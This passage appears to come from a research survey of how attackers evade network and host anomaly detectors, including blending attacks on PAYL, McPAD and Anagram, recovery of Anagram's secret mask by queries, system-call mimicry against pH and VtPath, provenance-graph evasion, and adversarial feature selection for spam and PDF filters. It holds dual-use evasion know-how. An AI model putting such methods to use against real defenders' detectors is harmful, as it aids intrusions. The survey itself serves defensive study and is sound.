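The classifiers differ in the byte pairs they count. PAYL's 2-gram model counts neighbouring bytes, while McPAD also counts pairs with a fixed number v of bytes between them and trains one classifier for each value of v. In the word "index", the pairs for v = 0 are in, nd, de and ex, and the pairs for v = 1 are id, ne and dx. Each value of v gives 256² = 65,536 possible pairs, whereas a model of three-byte sequences would have almost 17 million features. McPAD reduces the number further by grouping features into clusters. Together, the classifiers recover some of the information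 about byte order that longer sequences would provide, although no profile records the bytes between the two in a pair.

McPAD then combines the classifiers' outputs. It converts each output into an estimate pᵢ(x) of how probable the packet x is in normal traffic. Under the averaging rule it calculates

y(x) = (1/L) Σᵢ pᵢ(x),

where L is the number of classifiers, and raises an alarm if y(x) falls below a threshold. Other rules use the product, the minimum, the maximum or a majority vote.

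The choice of rule matters a lot for evasion. Suppose three classifiers give a packet 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. The packet passes under the averaging rule, with a mean of 0.53, even though it hardly fits the third profile. It also passes under the maximum rule and a majority vote, but not under the minimum rule. Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, writes that McPAD forces the attacker to craft a payload that looks normal to all its models. Strictly, that is true only of the minimum rule, since under averaging a good match on some profiles can make up for a poor match on another.

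Even so, matching several profiles should be harder than matching one. The attacker has only one substitution table to adjust for each packet, and a table that gives the right frequencies for neighbouring bytes may give the wrong ones for bytes three or five positions apart. For this reason, Fogla considers multiple models a better defence than one, provided their features are independent, and cites earlier work in which such a detector was effective against blending attacks.

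A fair comparison with PAYL must hold the overall false positive rate fixed, which removes part of the benefit of using several profiles. Suppose ten profiles each wrongly flag 1% of normal packets, their errors are independent, and a flag from any one profile raises an alarm. The combined false positive rate is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the operator has to set each profile to flag only about 0.1% of normal packets, which gives the attacker more room to evade each one. If the profiles tend to flag the same normal packets, their thresholds need less loosening, but the profiles are also less independent.

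The problem gets worse at false positive rates of 10⁻⁵ or lower, which McPAD's designers consider necessary because attacks are rare. If one packet in 100,000 is malicious and the detector catches all such packets, only about one alarm in a thousand is real at a false positive rate of 1%. At a rate of 10⁻⁵, about half are.

McPAD's profiles are also not fully independent, although each classifier has its own. Padding copied in long stretches from real requests has roughly normal pair frequencies at every distance, so it brings a packet closer to all the profiles. The exploit and its decoder still add abnormal pairs, but enough padding dilutes them. McPAD's advantage is therefore probably greatest against attacks built for PAYL, because their padding reproduces only the frequencies of single bytes or neighbouring pairs.

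### Longer byte sequences

Wang, Parekh and Stolfo (2006), in *Anagram*, responded to the first attacks on PAYL by modelling longer sequences, which worked best at five or six bytes. A trillion different five-byte sequences are possible, and a packet contains only a thousand or so, so no realistic amount of traffic would be enough to estimate their frequencies. Anagram records only whether a sequence has ever occurred in training. The anomaly score is

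score = N_new / T,

where T is the number of sequences in the packet and N_new is the number that never occurred in training.

Anagram stores the known sequences in a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. Several hash functions turn each training sequence into positions in the row, and Anagram sets those bits to one. To look up a sequence, it calculates the positions in the same way. If any of the bits is zero, the sequence is certainly new. If all are one, Anagram treats it as known, although other sequences may have set those bits by coincidence. Such errors help the attacker because foreign content passes as known, but they are rare if the filter is large enough. With three hash functions, a filter of two megabytes holds about 5.6 million sequences.

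Ignoring the frequencies improved detection. Wang and colleagues trained both versions on 90 hours of traffic to a university web server and tested them on the next 72 hours, adding real worms and other attacks. They counted an attack as detected if the detector flagged at least 80% of its packets. When the detectors were set to catch every attack using five-byte sequences, the false positive rate was 0.089% with frequencies and 0.006% without them. For three-byte sequences, the rates were 30.4% and 0.021%.

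Anagram also has a second filter, which contains sequences from attack signatures and about 500 viruses. A new sequence that appears in this filter counts five times. Anagram is therefore not quite a pure one-class detector. The second filter does little against blending attacks because encryption hides the known sequences.

Wang and colleagues adapted a worm that had been written to evade PAYL, padding its packets with long web addresses from the target site. Anagram detected all six versions they tried. The longest packets, at 1,460 bytes, had room for up to 1,191 bytes of padding, but 15% to 20% of their sequences still came from the attack and were new. In the worst case, detecting them required a false positive rate of about 0.1%. The test was partly adaptive, since the padding was adapted to Anagram but the encoding was not.

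The result also depends on a narrow margin. Song, Locasto and colleagues (2009) note in *On the infeasibility of modeling polymorphic shellcode* that Anagram may need a threshold of up to 25%, depending on the traffic it models. At that threshold, packets with 15% to 20% new sequences would pass. The group, which included one of Anagram's designers, built padding from fragments likely to be in the target's profile. With enough padding, their attacks passed Anagram at sequence lengths of up to five bytes. The attacks needed at least two packets because one packet cannot hold both the exploit and enough padding. Preparing the fragments took about 45 seconds per target.

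### A secret mask

Song and colleagues do not describe using a secret mask in their test, although Wang and colleagues had already proposed one in 2006. The mask is a random pattern of 0s and 1s, for example 100 positions long, that Anagram repeats along the packet. Anagram joins the bytes that line up with 1s into one string and the bytes that line up with 0s into another, scores the two strings separately and keeps the higher score.

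Suppose a packet has 1,000 sequences, of which 150 are new, and the threshold is 20%. Tested whole, the packet scores 15% and passes. If the mask puts all the new sequences into one half, that half scores 30% and Anagram raises an alarm. To evade detection reliably, the attacker needs enough padding in each half to keep it below the threshold, which is difficult without knowing the mask.

An attacker who doesn't know the mask could try spreading the foreign bytes evenly through the packet, so that almost any mask would divide them about equally. But spreading them out creates more new sequences. With five-byte sequences, a continuous run of 30 foreign bytes creates 34 new sequences, while 30 isolated bytes create 150. Some parts of an exploit also have to stay together to work.

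Over ten random masks for each sequence length, the average false positive rate at full detection was comparable to the ordinary detector's, but the rate varied more from mask to mask. Wang and colleagues also tried training separate PAYL profiles for secret parts of the packet. This stopped the blending attack but added substantially to the computing load, so for Anagram they randomised only the test and kept a single profile.

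Neither version of Anagram is good at detecting extreme padding, where each packet carries a single instruction of the attack and is otherwise normal. Catching such packets requires a threshold close to zero, at which Anagram flags 10% to 25% of all traffic. Wang and colleagues suggest sending the flagged requests to a shadow server, a slower copy of the real server that safely checks whether a request is an attack. If the shadow server takes 20% longer, they estimate that the false positive rate can reach about 10% before average response time rises by 1%. Their own formula gives a limit of 5%, since 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. One protection tool they mention triples the running time, so a false positive rate of 10% would make the average response 20% slower.

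### One chance in X

Fogla estimates that if the defender secretly chooses one of X profiles, an attacker who matches only one has about a 1 in X chance of evading detection. The attacker can instead try to match all X profiles, but that may be much harder.

How much this helps depends on how different the profiles really are. If an attack built for one profile passes each of the others with probability q, its chance of success is

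1/X + (1 − 1/X)q.

With ten profiles and q = 0, the attacker succeeds 10% of the time. With q = 0.2, the success rate rises to 28%, and adding more profiles cannot bring it below 20%. Anagram's masks are far from independent in this sense because they all use the same Bloom filter. Normal padding counts as normal under every mask, and the secret affects only how the foreign parts are grouped.

Every profile must also be good enough on its own. If one of ten profiles misses a certain attack, that attack gets through 10% of the time without any disguise. Fogla recognises that profiles that are both partly independent and individually adequate may be hard to find. Anagram illustrates the difficulty. A mask of 100 positions could take about 10³⁰ forms, but Wang and colleagues found that a completely random mask performs poorly because it breaks up the sequences that Anagram is supposed to recognise.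 They therefore required every run of zeros or ones to be at least ten positions long. By calculation, this leaves roughly 4.5 million ways to divide the 100 positions. They also excluded very unequal divisions, which caused many false alarms.

Four million masks would still be enough if the attacker had one guess and had to get the whole mask right. The formula also assumes a single attempt. If the secret is fixed and there are ten independent profiles, an attacker who tries each profile in turn is certain to succeed by the tenth attempt, although the failed attempts cause alarms. The defense is weaker still if the attacker can work out the secret piece by piece.

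### Learning the secret from the detector's answers

Pastrana Portillo showed that this is possible for Anagram. The attacker can send any payload and learns whether Anagram flags it, but does not see the scores. The attacker also needs upper limits on the length of the mask and the number of sets into which it divides the packet. These limits can be generous, but higher limits mean more work.

The method starts with a payload that the detector only just accepts. Adding an unusual byte usually causes an alarm if the byte falls in the highest-scoring set, but not if it falls in another. The attacker can therefore work out where the mask changes from one set to the next. Some results near these borders are misleading, so the attacker repeats the test with several payloads and takes a majority vote.

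Pastrana Portillo tested masks of 128 to 256 bytes with two to seven sets, for sequences of five to seven bytes. The table gives the average share of the mask that the attack got wrong.

| Number of sets | Error with 10 payloads | Error with 40 payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 0% |
| 3 | 51% | 0% |
| 4 | 56% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 4% |
| 6 | 64% | 8% |
| 7 | 68% | 7% |

With 40 payloads, recovery took between 40 seconds and two minutes of computing time. The number of queries is less clear. Pastrana Portillo gives an average of between 100 and 6,000, but the scale on the accompanying plots runs to 400,000. The larger numbers look more plausible, because testing every position of a 128-byte mask with 40 payloads takes about 5,000 queries for one set alone, and longer masks with more sets need many times that. Even so, the attacker needs far fewer queries than there are possible masks, because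 each answer rules out many masks at once.

The attack's main weakness is that the attacker needs access to the detector. Pastrana Portillo does not claim that the attack would work in practice, but describes two situations in which it might. In one, the attacker has temporary control of a trained detector that is not in use, for example as an outside auditor. In the other, the detector is running and the attacker learns its outputs from an insider, a compromised machine or differences in response time. Queries to a running detector would set off many alarms, so the attacker would have to spread them over a long period.

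Defenders can unintentionally make these answers easier to observe. A detector that blocks flagged requests reveals its decision to the sender, who gets no reply. The shadow server would help against extreme padding, but it handles flagged requests more slowly, and a patient attacker might be able to measure the delay, which could leak the mask.

Once the attacker knows the mask, it can become a disadvantage for the defender. Where the mask joins two blocks that were not neighbours in the packet, new sequences appear even in normal traffic. With sequences of five bytes and blocks of ten, up to four in ten sequences cross such a join. The defender has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, and the attacker can hide foreign content at the joins, where it adds little to the count. Pastrana Portillo demonstrated this with a small script attack on a web page:

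| Payload | Score without mask | Score with mask |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Ordinary padding | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Padding arranged around the mask | 0.60 | 0.38 |

The threshold with the mask was 0.55, so the third payload passed. Pastrana Portillo concludes that randomisation can make Anagram weaker once an attacker has recovered the mask. The second row suggests that it can do so even when the attacker does not know the mask. The payload with ordinary padding was above the threshold of the detector without a mask, but its score of 0.53 is below the threshold of the detector with one. In this example the higher threshold alone was enough to let the attack through, and knowing the mask only gave the attacker a larger margin. The example covers one payload and one mask, so it does not show how often this happens.

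Anagram's secrecy has been broken, and so has that of KIDS, a detector that Mrdovic and Drazenovic presented in 2010. KIDS uses a secret key to determine how it extracts features from a payload. Pastrana Portillo reports that Estévez-Tapiador and colleagues broke its secrecy in 2013. A cipher also uses a secret key, but it is designed to protect that key even from someone who can choose its inputs and study the outputs. An anomaly detector has to give similar outputs for similar packets, so its outputs tend to reveal how it works.

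### Changing the secret

Pastrana Portillo suggests drawing a new mask for every packet, possibly with a different length and number of sets. Answers about one mask would then be useless against the next, which would stop the recovery attack. Pastrana Portillo did not test how this would affect detection. The threshold would have to suit every mask, including those that give normal packets unusually high scores, so it could let more attacks through under the other masks.

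Using a new mask for every packet also lowers the attacker's odds. An attack that fits one of ten independent profiles and needs three packets succeeds one time in ten if the detector keeps the same profile throughout. If the detector draws a new profile for each packet and a single alarm is enough to stop the attack, the chance falls to one in a thousand. The gain is much smaller for an attack that does not depend on a particular mask. If each packet would pass under 90% of masks, all three get through 73% of the time.

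## Richer profiles of program behaviour: from system calls to provenance graphs

Unlike PAYL, McPAD and Anagram, which inspect data on its way to a program, host-based detectors watch what a program does while it runs. Researchers have tried to harden these detectors by recording more in the normal profile. They first added the order of a program's actions, then the place in the code that each action came from, and finally the connections between processes, files and network traffic.

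### Short sequences of system calls

A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. In the 1990s, Forrest and colleagues built a detector that stores every sequence of six consecutive calls a program makes in normal use and later counts the sequences it has not stored. If a mail program suddenly opened a file, listened for network connections and started a new process, several of its call sequences would probably be new.

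Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, ask how an attacker who knows the detector could avoid producing new runs of system calls. They assume the attacker can take over the program without making any system calls, which is often realistic because a memory overflow changes only which code runs next. The attacker also needs to know the profile, but can approximate it by collecting profiles from several machines with the same software and keeping the sequences they share. In a mimicry attack, the host counterpart of a blending attack, the attacker then makes the harmful calls within a sequence that the detector accepts.

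Wagner and Soto describe the problem with two sets. A contains every sequence of calls that the detector accepts, and M contains every sequence that achieves the attacker's aim. A mimicry attack exists exactly when

A ∩ M ≠ ∅.

Both sets can take the form of finite automata. For A, the state is the last five calls, and a transition to the next call exists if the resulting run of six is in the profile. M is large because the attacker can add calls that do nothing. A request to open a file that doesn't exist fails harmlessly, but the detector ignores arguments and results, so it treats the request like any other. If N is the set of calls that the attacker can neutralise and M₁ to Mₙ are the harmful ones, every sequence of the form

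N\* M₁ N\* M₂ N\* … N\* Mₙ N\*

does the same harm, where N\* stands for any number of calls from N. Checking whether two such automata overlap takes polynomial time, and Wagner and Soto's search ran in less than a second. Fogla and Lee's blending problem was harder because a single encoding had to suit the whole attack, while this attacker can insert padding wherever it helps.

Wagner and Soto tested the idea on pH, a descendant of Forrest's detector, after training it for two days on downloads from an FTP server. They took a published attack that ends by opening a command shell and found that no version of it would pass, because three of its calls could not occur in any sequence that the profile accepted. They then changed the attack to add an administrator account to the password file instead. The new version needed eight harmful calls, and the search produced an accepted sequence of well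 over a hundred calls that contained all eight.

The profile had ruled out the original attack, but the attacker did not need a shell. An empty intersection therefore shows only that the detector stops the attacks the defender thought to include in M.

The disguised sequence contained no unfamiliar runs, so it would pass at any threshold, even one that caused many false alarms. Wagner and Soto confirmed this with a stricter detector from the same family, but did not run the attack on a protected machine. They studied one attack on one server, which proves that evasion is possible but does not give an evasion rate.

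### Choosing the window length

The detector's window length is the number of consecutive calls it compares. Wagner and Soto cite independent work from the same year by Tan, Killourhy and Maxion, who looked for blind spots in a detector of this kind and altered common attacks to exploit them. The window length determines one of these blind spots.

Suppose each letter stands for a system call, the detector has seen only the normal sequence ABCDEBCF, and an attack makes the calls ABCF.

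| Window length | Windows in the attack | Windows missing from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | AB, BC, CF | none |
| 3 | ABC, BCF | none |
| 4 | ABCF | ABCF |

The attack joins two fragments of normal behaviour, and only a window of at least four calls can detect the join. A defender with a set of simulated attacks can find the shortest unfamiliar sequence in each and choose a window long enough to cover any of these sequences. The attacker model then directly determines the detector's window length. Fogla avoided letting an attacker model shape the detector in this way when he redesigned PAYL.

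Feng, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2003) warn in *Anomaly Detection Using Call Stack Information* that longer windows cause more false alarms and that the training data required may grow exponentially with window length. For example, if ABCF were a rare but harmless sequence missing from the training data, a window of four would flag it but a window of three would not.

The attacker can also respond to a longer window. If the attack only needs A followed at some point by F, the attacker can make all eight calls of ABCDEBCF and ensure that the six in the middle have no effect. The detector then receives exactly the normal sequence, so no window length helps. A longer window makes it harder to join fragments of normal behaviour, but doesn't stop an attacker who can copy a whole normal run.

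A later version of pH increased the window from six system calls to nine. Wagner and Soto thought this might improve security but did not test it.

### Adding the call stack

Wagner and Soto recommended recording the arguments of system calls and whether the calls fail. Feng and colleagues instead added the call stack, which lists the functions that a program has started but not finished and the address in the code to which each will return.

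At every system call, the detector VtPath reads the return addresses on the program's call stack and the address of the current instruction. It compares this list with the one from the previous call to work out how the program got from one to the other. If the list changes from 10, 24, 61 to 10, 30, 75, the program must have left the function containing 61, moved from 24 to 30 in the calling function, and entered another function to reach 75. VtPath raises an alarm if an address or a path did not occur in training.

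This rules out the simplest form of mimicry, in which the attacker's own code makes the system calls, because those calls come from unfamiliar addresses. It also makes skipping part of a program harder. For example, a program might call the same function from two branches, one for ordinary users and one for administrators. An attacker could enter the function from the ordinary branch and overwrite its return address to make it return to the administrator branch. If both branches make the same system calls, the order of the calls looks normal, but the path between them looks abnormal.

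Feng and colleagues built two attacks that changed a program's path in similar ways. VtPath detected both. A sequence detector missed both, as did an earlier detector by Sekar and colleagues that recorded the location of each call but not the whole stack. VtPath and Sekar's detector both caught Wagner and Soto's mimicry attack, but only VtPath caught it after Feng and colleagues disguised it further.

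VtPath achieved this with almost the same false positive rate on an FTP server as Feng and colleagues' own version of Sekar's detector. After training on more than a million system calls, neither detector raised a false alarm on test traces of one million to several million calls. Scripts generated the traffic, however, and real users may be less predictable. VtPath adds detail about each call but compares only two consecutive calls, so it avoids much of the extra training that a long window needs. Both detectors intercepted system calls in a way that, by Sekar and colleagues' estimate, adds 100% to 250% to a program's running time. Feng and colleagues expected interception inside the operating system to add much less.

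This is a useful comparison of richer and poorer profiles at similar false positive rates, but it covers only a handful of attacks, and the disguised one was aimed at Sekar's detector rather than VtPath. Feng and colleagues also described an attack that VtPath would miss. If the attacker jumps within a function between two system calls, the stack can look normal at both calls.

### How attackers regained control

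Two years later, Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues (2005), in *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, attacked VtPath and Sekar's detector. They observed that an attacker can easily make one undetected system call. The attacker's code writes a false history onto the call stack, then jumps to the instruction where the program itself makes the call. But the program then continues from a legitimate address and the attacker loses control, which is a problem because most attacks need several calls.

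Their solution is to change some of the program's data before making the call. Many programs keep a table of the addresses of shared library functions. If the attacker replaces one of these addresses, the program jumps back to the attacker's code the next time it uses that function. The attacker can then forge another stack and make another call. By repeating this, the attacker can make any sequence of calls that the profile allows, and once again only has to get the order right.

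If no convenient address is available, the attacker may still find an instruction in the program that can overwrite a return address after the detector has checked it. Kruegel and colleagues wrote a tool to find such instructions by symbolic execution. It follows the program with unknowns in place of actual values, then solves for values that return control to the attacker's code.

The tool produced working attacks on three small vulnerable programs, and neither detector flagged any of the attacks. In one, the attacker skipped the password check and replaced a command that the program was about to run with administrator rights. Every system call came from the right place in the right order. Only the command was wrong, so a profile that included arguments might have caught the attack.

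Kruegel and colleagues also ran the tool from 100 random starting points in each of three widely used servers:

| Program | Regained control | Reached the end of a function with no known caller | Search limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache web server | 83 | 12 | 5 |
| FTP server | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Mail server | 88 | 11 | 1 |

A real attacker could often supply the missing caller, so the middle column probably overstates the difficulty. These figures measure how often the attacker could get control back, which is not the same as an evasion rate. A complete attack would also need a vulnerability and a sequence of calls that the detector accepts.

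In *Static Analysis on x86 Executables for Preventing Automatic Mimicry Attacks*, Bruschi, Cavallaro and Lanzi (2007) proposed a defence against Kruegel and colleagues' automated attack. It analyses the program in advance and uses a graph of the possible paths within and between its functions. Stopping that attack would not show that the defence also works against an attacker who looks for another way to regain control.

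### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph records how processes, files and network connections on a computer interact. These are its nodes, and each edge is a system call that links two of them. When a browser writes a file that then runs as a new process and contacts an unfamiliar server, the graph connects these events even if thousands of unrelated system calls separate them.

*Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (Goyal, Han and colleagues, 2023) tested five detectors that learn from normal provenance graphs. Most of them cut the graph into small pieces, summarise the pieces as a list of numbers and measure how far that list is from the lists for normal graphs. The simulated attacker already has access to the computer and can read its activity logs. The attacker may only add activity, not remove any, and only through processes the attacker controls. The original attack must still work.

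These restrictions don't help much. If a detector measures the share of each kind of piece in a graph, the attacker can dilute the malicious pieces with normal ones, as with padding in a blending attack. The added activity has a malicious process as its ancestor, but the detectors follow connections for only a limited distance. Unicorn, one of the five, follows them for three steps. The attacker can start a short chain of extra processes and put the copied activity at the end, where its surroundings look normal. If a detector followed connections further, the attacker would need a longer chain, which would probably be easy to add.

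Another detector, ProvDetector, examines only the 20 rarest paths in the graph and raises an alarm if at least three of them fail to match normal behaviour. Goyal and colleagues found a normal path even rarer than the attack's paths and inserted 18 copies of it, which left room for only two attack paths among the 20.

All five detectors missed every disguised attack. The main dataset contained 100 recordings of a single browser attack, so the 100% evasion rate covers many variations in background activity but only one kind of intrusion. Goyal and colleagues also got a more complex attack from a second dataset past three of the detectors. On the main dataset, evading ProvDetector took about 9,000 extra edges, and evading Unicorn took about 40,000. Evading the simpler StreamSpot initially took up to 300,000, but only about 40,000 once the attacker copied normal activity in its usual proportions.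 Unicorn records how common each kind of piece is and how the graph changes over time, but this extra detail did not increase the number of edges needed to evade it in these experiments.

Goyal and colleagues then changed the detectors' settings and replayed the attacks they had built for the original settings. The table shows some of the results.

| Detector and setting | Undisguised attacks detected | False positive rate | Evasion rate |
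|---|---|---|---|
| StreamSpot, pieces of 50 nodes (original) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| StreamSpot, pieces of 60 nodes | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Unicorn, summary of 2,000 numbers (original) | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Unicorn, summary of 4,000 numbers | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| ProvDetector, paths of up to 10 edges (original) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| ProvDetector, paths of up to 20 edges | 100% | 8% | 86% |

Path length in ProvDetector plays a similar role to window length in a sequence detector. ProvDetector caught none of the undisguised attacks with paths of four edges, 21% with six, and all of them with eight. Increasing the length from 10 to 20 was the only change that caught any disguised attacks, but it also raised the false positive rate from zero to 8%. The longer paths may have revealed something about the disguise, or the detector may simply have become more likely to flag any activity. The test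 was also static, so an attacker who knew the new length might have restored the evasion rate to 100%.

Combining detectors did not stop the attacker either. Goyal and colleagues ran StreamSpot, Unicorn and ProvDetector together on the attack from the second dataset. StreamSpot and Unicorn caught the attack when the attacker added the rare paths last, but all three detectors missed it when the attacker added those paths first and then restored the normal proportions. An attacker can find an order that works by testing copies of the detectors.

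Most of these experiments edited recorded graphs, so Goyal and colleagues also attacked a running virtual machine, where a script visited legitimate websites to create normal activity. With access to the victim's logs, the attacker evaded all three detectors. An attacker who had to guess which websites the victim visited still evaded StreamSpot and Unicorn, but only partly succeeded against ProvDetector. Keeping the logs secret may therefore help at least some detectors a little.

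### Hardening the graph detectors

Attackers can also replace suspicious actions instead of hiding them among added activity. *Evading Provenance-Based ML Detectors with Adversarial System Actions* (Mukherjee, Wiedemeier and colleagues, 2023) studies evasion through changes to what the attacker does on the machine. A defence that looks only for unusually large amounts of added activity might miss an attack that replaces rare actions with common ones. It would also have trouble with Goyal and colleagues' attacks, which often left the graph no larger than a normal one.

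Adversarial retraining is an obvious response, but *MirGuard* (2025), a paper on making provenance detectors robust to manipulated graphs, argues that malicious samples are scarce and that a detector retrained on known attacks may still miss new ones. Goyal and colleagues' data illustrate the scarcity, since all 100 of their attack graphs came from repetitions of one intrusion.

The disguised graphs would also make awkward training examples. The attack graphs in the main dataset averaged about 28,000 edges. After the attacker adds 300,000 edges of copied activity, more than 90% of the graph is behaviour the detector should accept. Labelling the whole graph malicious could train the detector to flag normal browsing. Labelling individual nodes would avoid this, but would require a detector that classifies each node separately.

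Some newer detectors judge individual nodes in the graph. Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban explain that these detectors consider what a node is, the order of events around it and its place in the graph, which weakens evasions that rely only on how frequent events are. This plausibly improves on whole-graph summaries, because normal activity elsewhere no longer dilutes the evidence about a malicious process. But those evasions were designed for older detectors, and new ones designed for node-level detectors might still work. VtPath also caught the mimicry attacks designed for simpler profiles, until Kruegel and colleagues built new ones for it.

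## Choosing features with the attacker in mind: spam and PDF filters

Researchers tried to harden host-based detectors by recording more about each event, but designers of spam and malware filters often want to record less. A spam filter could look for tens of thousands of words, but one that uses fewer is faster, easier to interpret and less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. Ordinary feature selection chooses the smaller set for its accuracy on data that nobody has manipulated, so an attacker can still be able to evade the resulting filter with very few changes.

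### Why fewer features can help the attacker

Imagine that every spam message contains the same ten words and that no legitimate message contains any of them. One filter gives each word a weight of 1 and flags messages that score 5 or more. A second filter uses only three of the words, gives each a weight of 3.3 and keeps the same threshold. Both filters classify these messages perfectly. To score below 5, a spammer has to remove or misspell six words with the first filter but only two with the second.

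Spammers can also add words typical of legitimate email, which lower the score, as Lowd and Meek describe in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. If either filter also gave some legitimate word a weight of −6, adding that one word would be enough to get the spam through.

The harm also appears in real detectors. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016) tested neural networks trained on reduced feature sets, starting from the lowest-ranked features. Their accuracy was generally comparable to that of the original network, but simulated attacks fooled them 82% of the time on average, and over 90% of the time when the set was very small. With fewer features, each one has more influence on the decision. Reducing the feature set does not always cause this harm, since some networks that kept the most important features resisted the attacks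 better.

Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, also found mixed effects from applying four ordinary feature-reduction methods to five malware classifiers. The two methods that rank features by how much they help prediction usually reduced the damage from an attack, while the other two often increased it. But their test-time attack added the same number to every feature of every sample, a much cruder change than a spammer would make.

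Whether a small feature set looks weak also depends on how one measures the attacker's changes. *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* (2018) treats feature selection as a possible defence, and normalises the size of those changes to compare models with different numbers of features. Dividing by the number of features, for example, would make the three-word filter look slightly harder to evade than the ten-word one, since the spammer must change two of three words (67%) instead of six of ten (60%). But a spammer has little reason to care about that percentage, because changing two words is less work than changing six.

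### Weight evenness

An obvious remedy is to avoid relying on a few heavy words. Zhang and colleagues credit Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, among others, with a measure of this called weight evenness. For a linear filter with d features, sort the weights by absolute size, largest first, and let r(k) be the share of the total that the first k weights make up. Weight evenness is then

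E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (r(1) + r(2) + … + r(d))].

If ten words have equal weights, the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. They add up to 5.5, so E is 1. If three words have equal weights and the other seven have none, the shares add up to 9 and E is 0.22. If a single word has all the weight, E is 0.

E is easy to calculate because it requires no simulated attacks, but it was a poor guide to how hard a filter is to evade. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost no correlation between E and the average number of features an attacker had to change. They suggest this is because E depends on the data only through the weights.

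The invented filters show two other problems with E. Deleting the seven unused words reduces d to 3 and raises E from 0.22 to 1, even though the filter's decisions don't change. E also doesn't depend on the threshold. It is 1 whether the ten-word filter flags messages with at least two of its words or at least nine, but a spammer would have to change nine words in the first case and only two in the second.

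### Adding hardness of evasion to the selection rule

Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the difficulty of evasion directly, by attacking the classifier during feature selection. To choose m features out of d, they look for the set θ that maximises

G(θ) + λS(θ).

G is the classifier's accuracy when it is not under attack, and S is how hard it is to evade, measured as the least effort an attacker needs, on average, to get past it. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the defender will give up for a higher S.

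Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they adapt two standard shortcuts. Forward selection starts with no features and builds up the set as follows:

1. Add each unused feature to the current set in turn, and train a classifier on each resulting set.
2. Estimate G and S for each classifier by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest.
3. Divide λ by the largest S found in this round, because S depends on the size of the set while G never exceeds 1.
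4. Keep the feature that gives the highest combined score, and repeat until the set has m features.

Backward elimination starts with all the features. In each round, it tries leaving out each feature in turn and permanently removes the one whose absence gives the highest combined score.

Suppose one candidate word gives an accuracy of 95% and forces the spammer to change two words on average, while another gives 94% and forces four changes. With λ = 0.5, the first scores 0.95 + 0.5 × 2/4 = 1.20 and the second scores 0.94 + 0.5 = 1.44, so the second is chosen. With λ = 0.01, the scores are 0.955 and 0.950, so the first is chosen. A λ of 0.5 looks extreme here, because the first word would need another 24 percentage points of accuracy to match the second. But in practice the sets compared in a given round differ by only one feature, so their values of S are probably close together once the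 set has grown.

Estimating S is easy for a linear filter with yes-or-no features. The simulated spammer makes the word change that lowers the score most, then the next, until the message passes. For a classifier with a curved boundary, Zhang and colleagues follow the gradient until the classifier accepts the sample, then move back towards the original attack while staying on the accepted side. They search once from the malicious sample and once from the nearest legitimate sample, because the first search can stall where the gradient is zero, and keep the closer result.

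If both searches miss the nearest evading point, S is too high. A feature set could then be selected because it makes the searches fail rather than because it makes evasion harder for a better attacker. Training on weak simulated attacks carries the same risk, but the linear filter avoids this problem with S.

The method is also slow. Choosing 100 words out of 500 by forward selection means evaluating 45,050 candidate sets. Ordinary forward selection also trains classifiers for all of them, but the adversarial version must attack those classifiers as well. Zhang and colleagues point out that this work usually happens before the filter goes into use, so the extra time may not matter much.

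### The spam and PDF experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested forward selection on spam and backward elimination on malicious PDF files, comparing each with the ordinary version of the same algorithm.

| | Spam | PDF files |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails | 5,591 legitimate and 5,993 malicious files |
| Features before selection | 500 words, present or absent | Counts of 114 keywords that name a file's internal objects |
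| Classifier | Linear support vector machine | Support vector machine with a curved border |
| Training samples per run | 2,500 | 500 |
| Number of runs | 5 | 10 |
| Features kept | 100, 200, 300 or 400 | 23, 46, 68 or 91 |
| Attacker's budget | Up to 20 words added or removed | Up to 50 keywords added, none removed |
| λ | 0.5 | 0.9 |

For the spam filter, they tried λ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and chose the largest that reduced detection of undisguised spam by no more than 1% at a false positive rate of 1%.

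The experiments included an attacker who knew the classifier completely and another who knew the selected features but had to train a surrogate classifier, using only 500 messages for the spam filter. Both made new attacks against each finished classifier, so the evaluation was adaptive, unlike Fogla's tests of the modified PAYL.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the two spam filters detected about the same share of undisguised spam. Ordinary selection sometimes did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. As the attacker changed more words, detection fell for both filters, but more slowly for the one with adversarially selected words. That filter detected significantly more of the altered spam at all four set sizes and against both attackers.

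Better feature selection makes light editing less effective, but the advantage does not last if the attacker can make enough changes. Even with only a surrogate, an attacker who changed up to 20 words could get past the filter almost every time. A spammer can easily change that many by appending a paragraph of ordinary text.

The filter's 500 candidate words also came from an ordinary selection method, which had reduced an initial list of more than 20,000 without much loss of accuracy. The experiment compares two ways of choosing from those 500 words, so it does not measure how much security the filter may have lost in the earlier reduction.

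The PDF results also favor adversarial selection, but they are less certain. It usually detected more attacks at the same false positive rate, without a significant loss in detecting undisguised attacks. But the results varied a lot from run to run, perhaps because the training sets were small and the decision boundary was curved. Only a few of the differences were statistically significant against the attacker with full knowledge. The improvement against the attacker with a surrogate was significant for sets of 23, 46 and 68 features once the attacker could add more than about three keywords.

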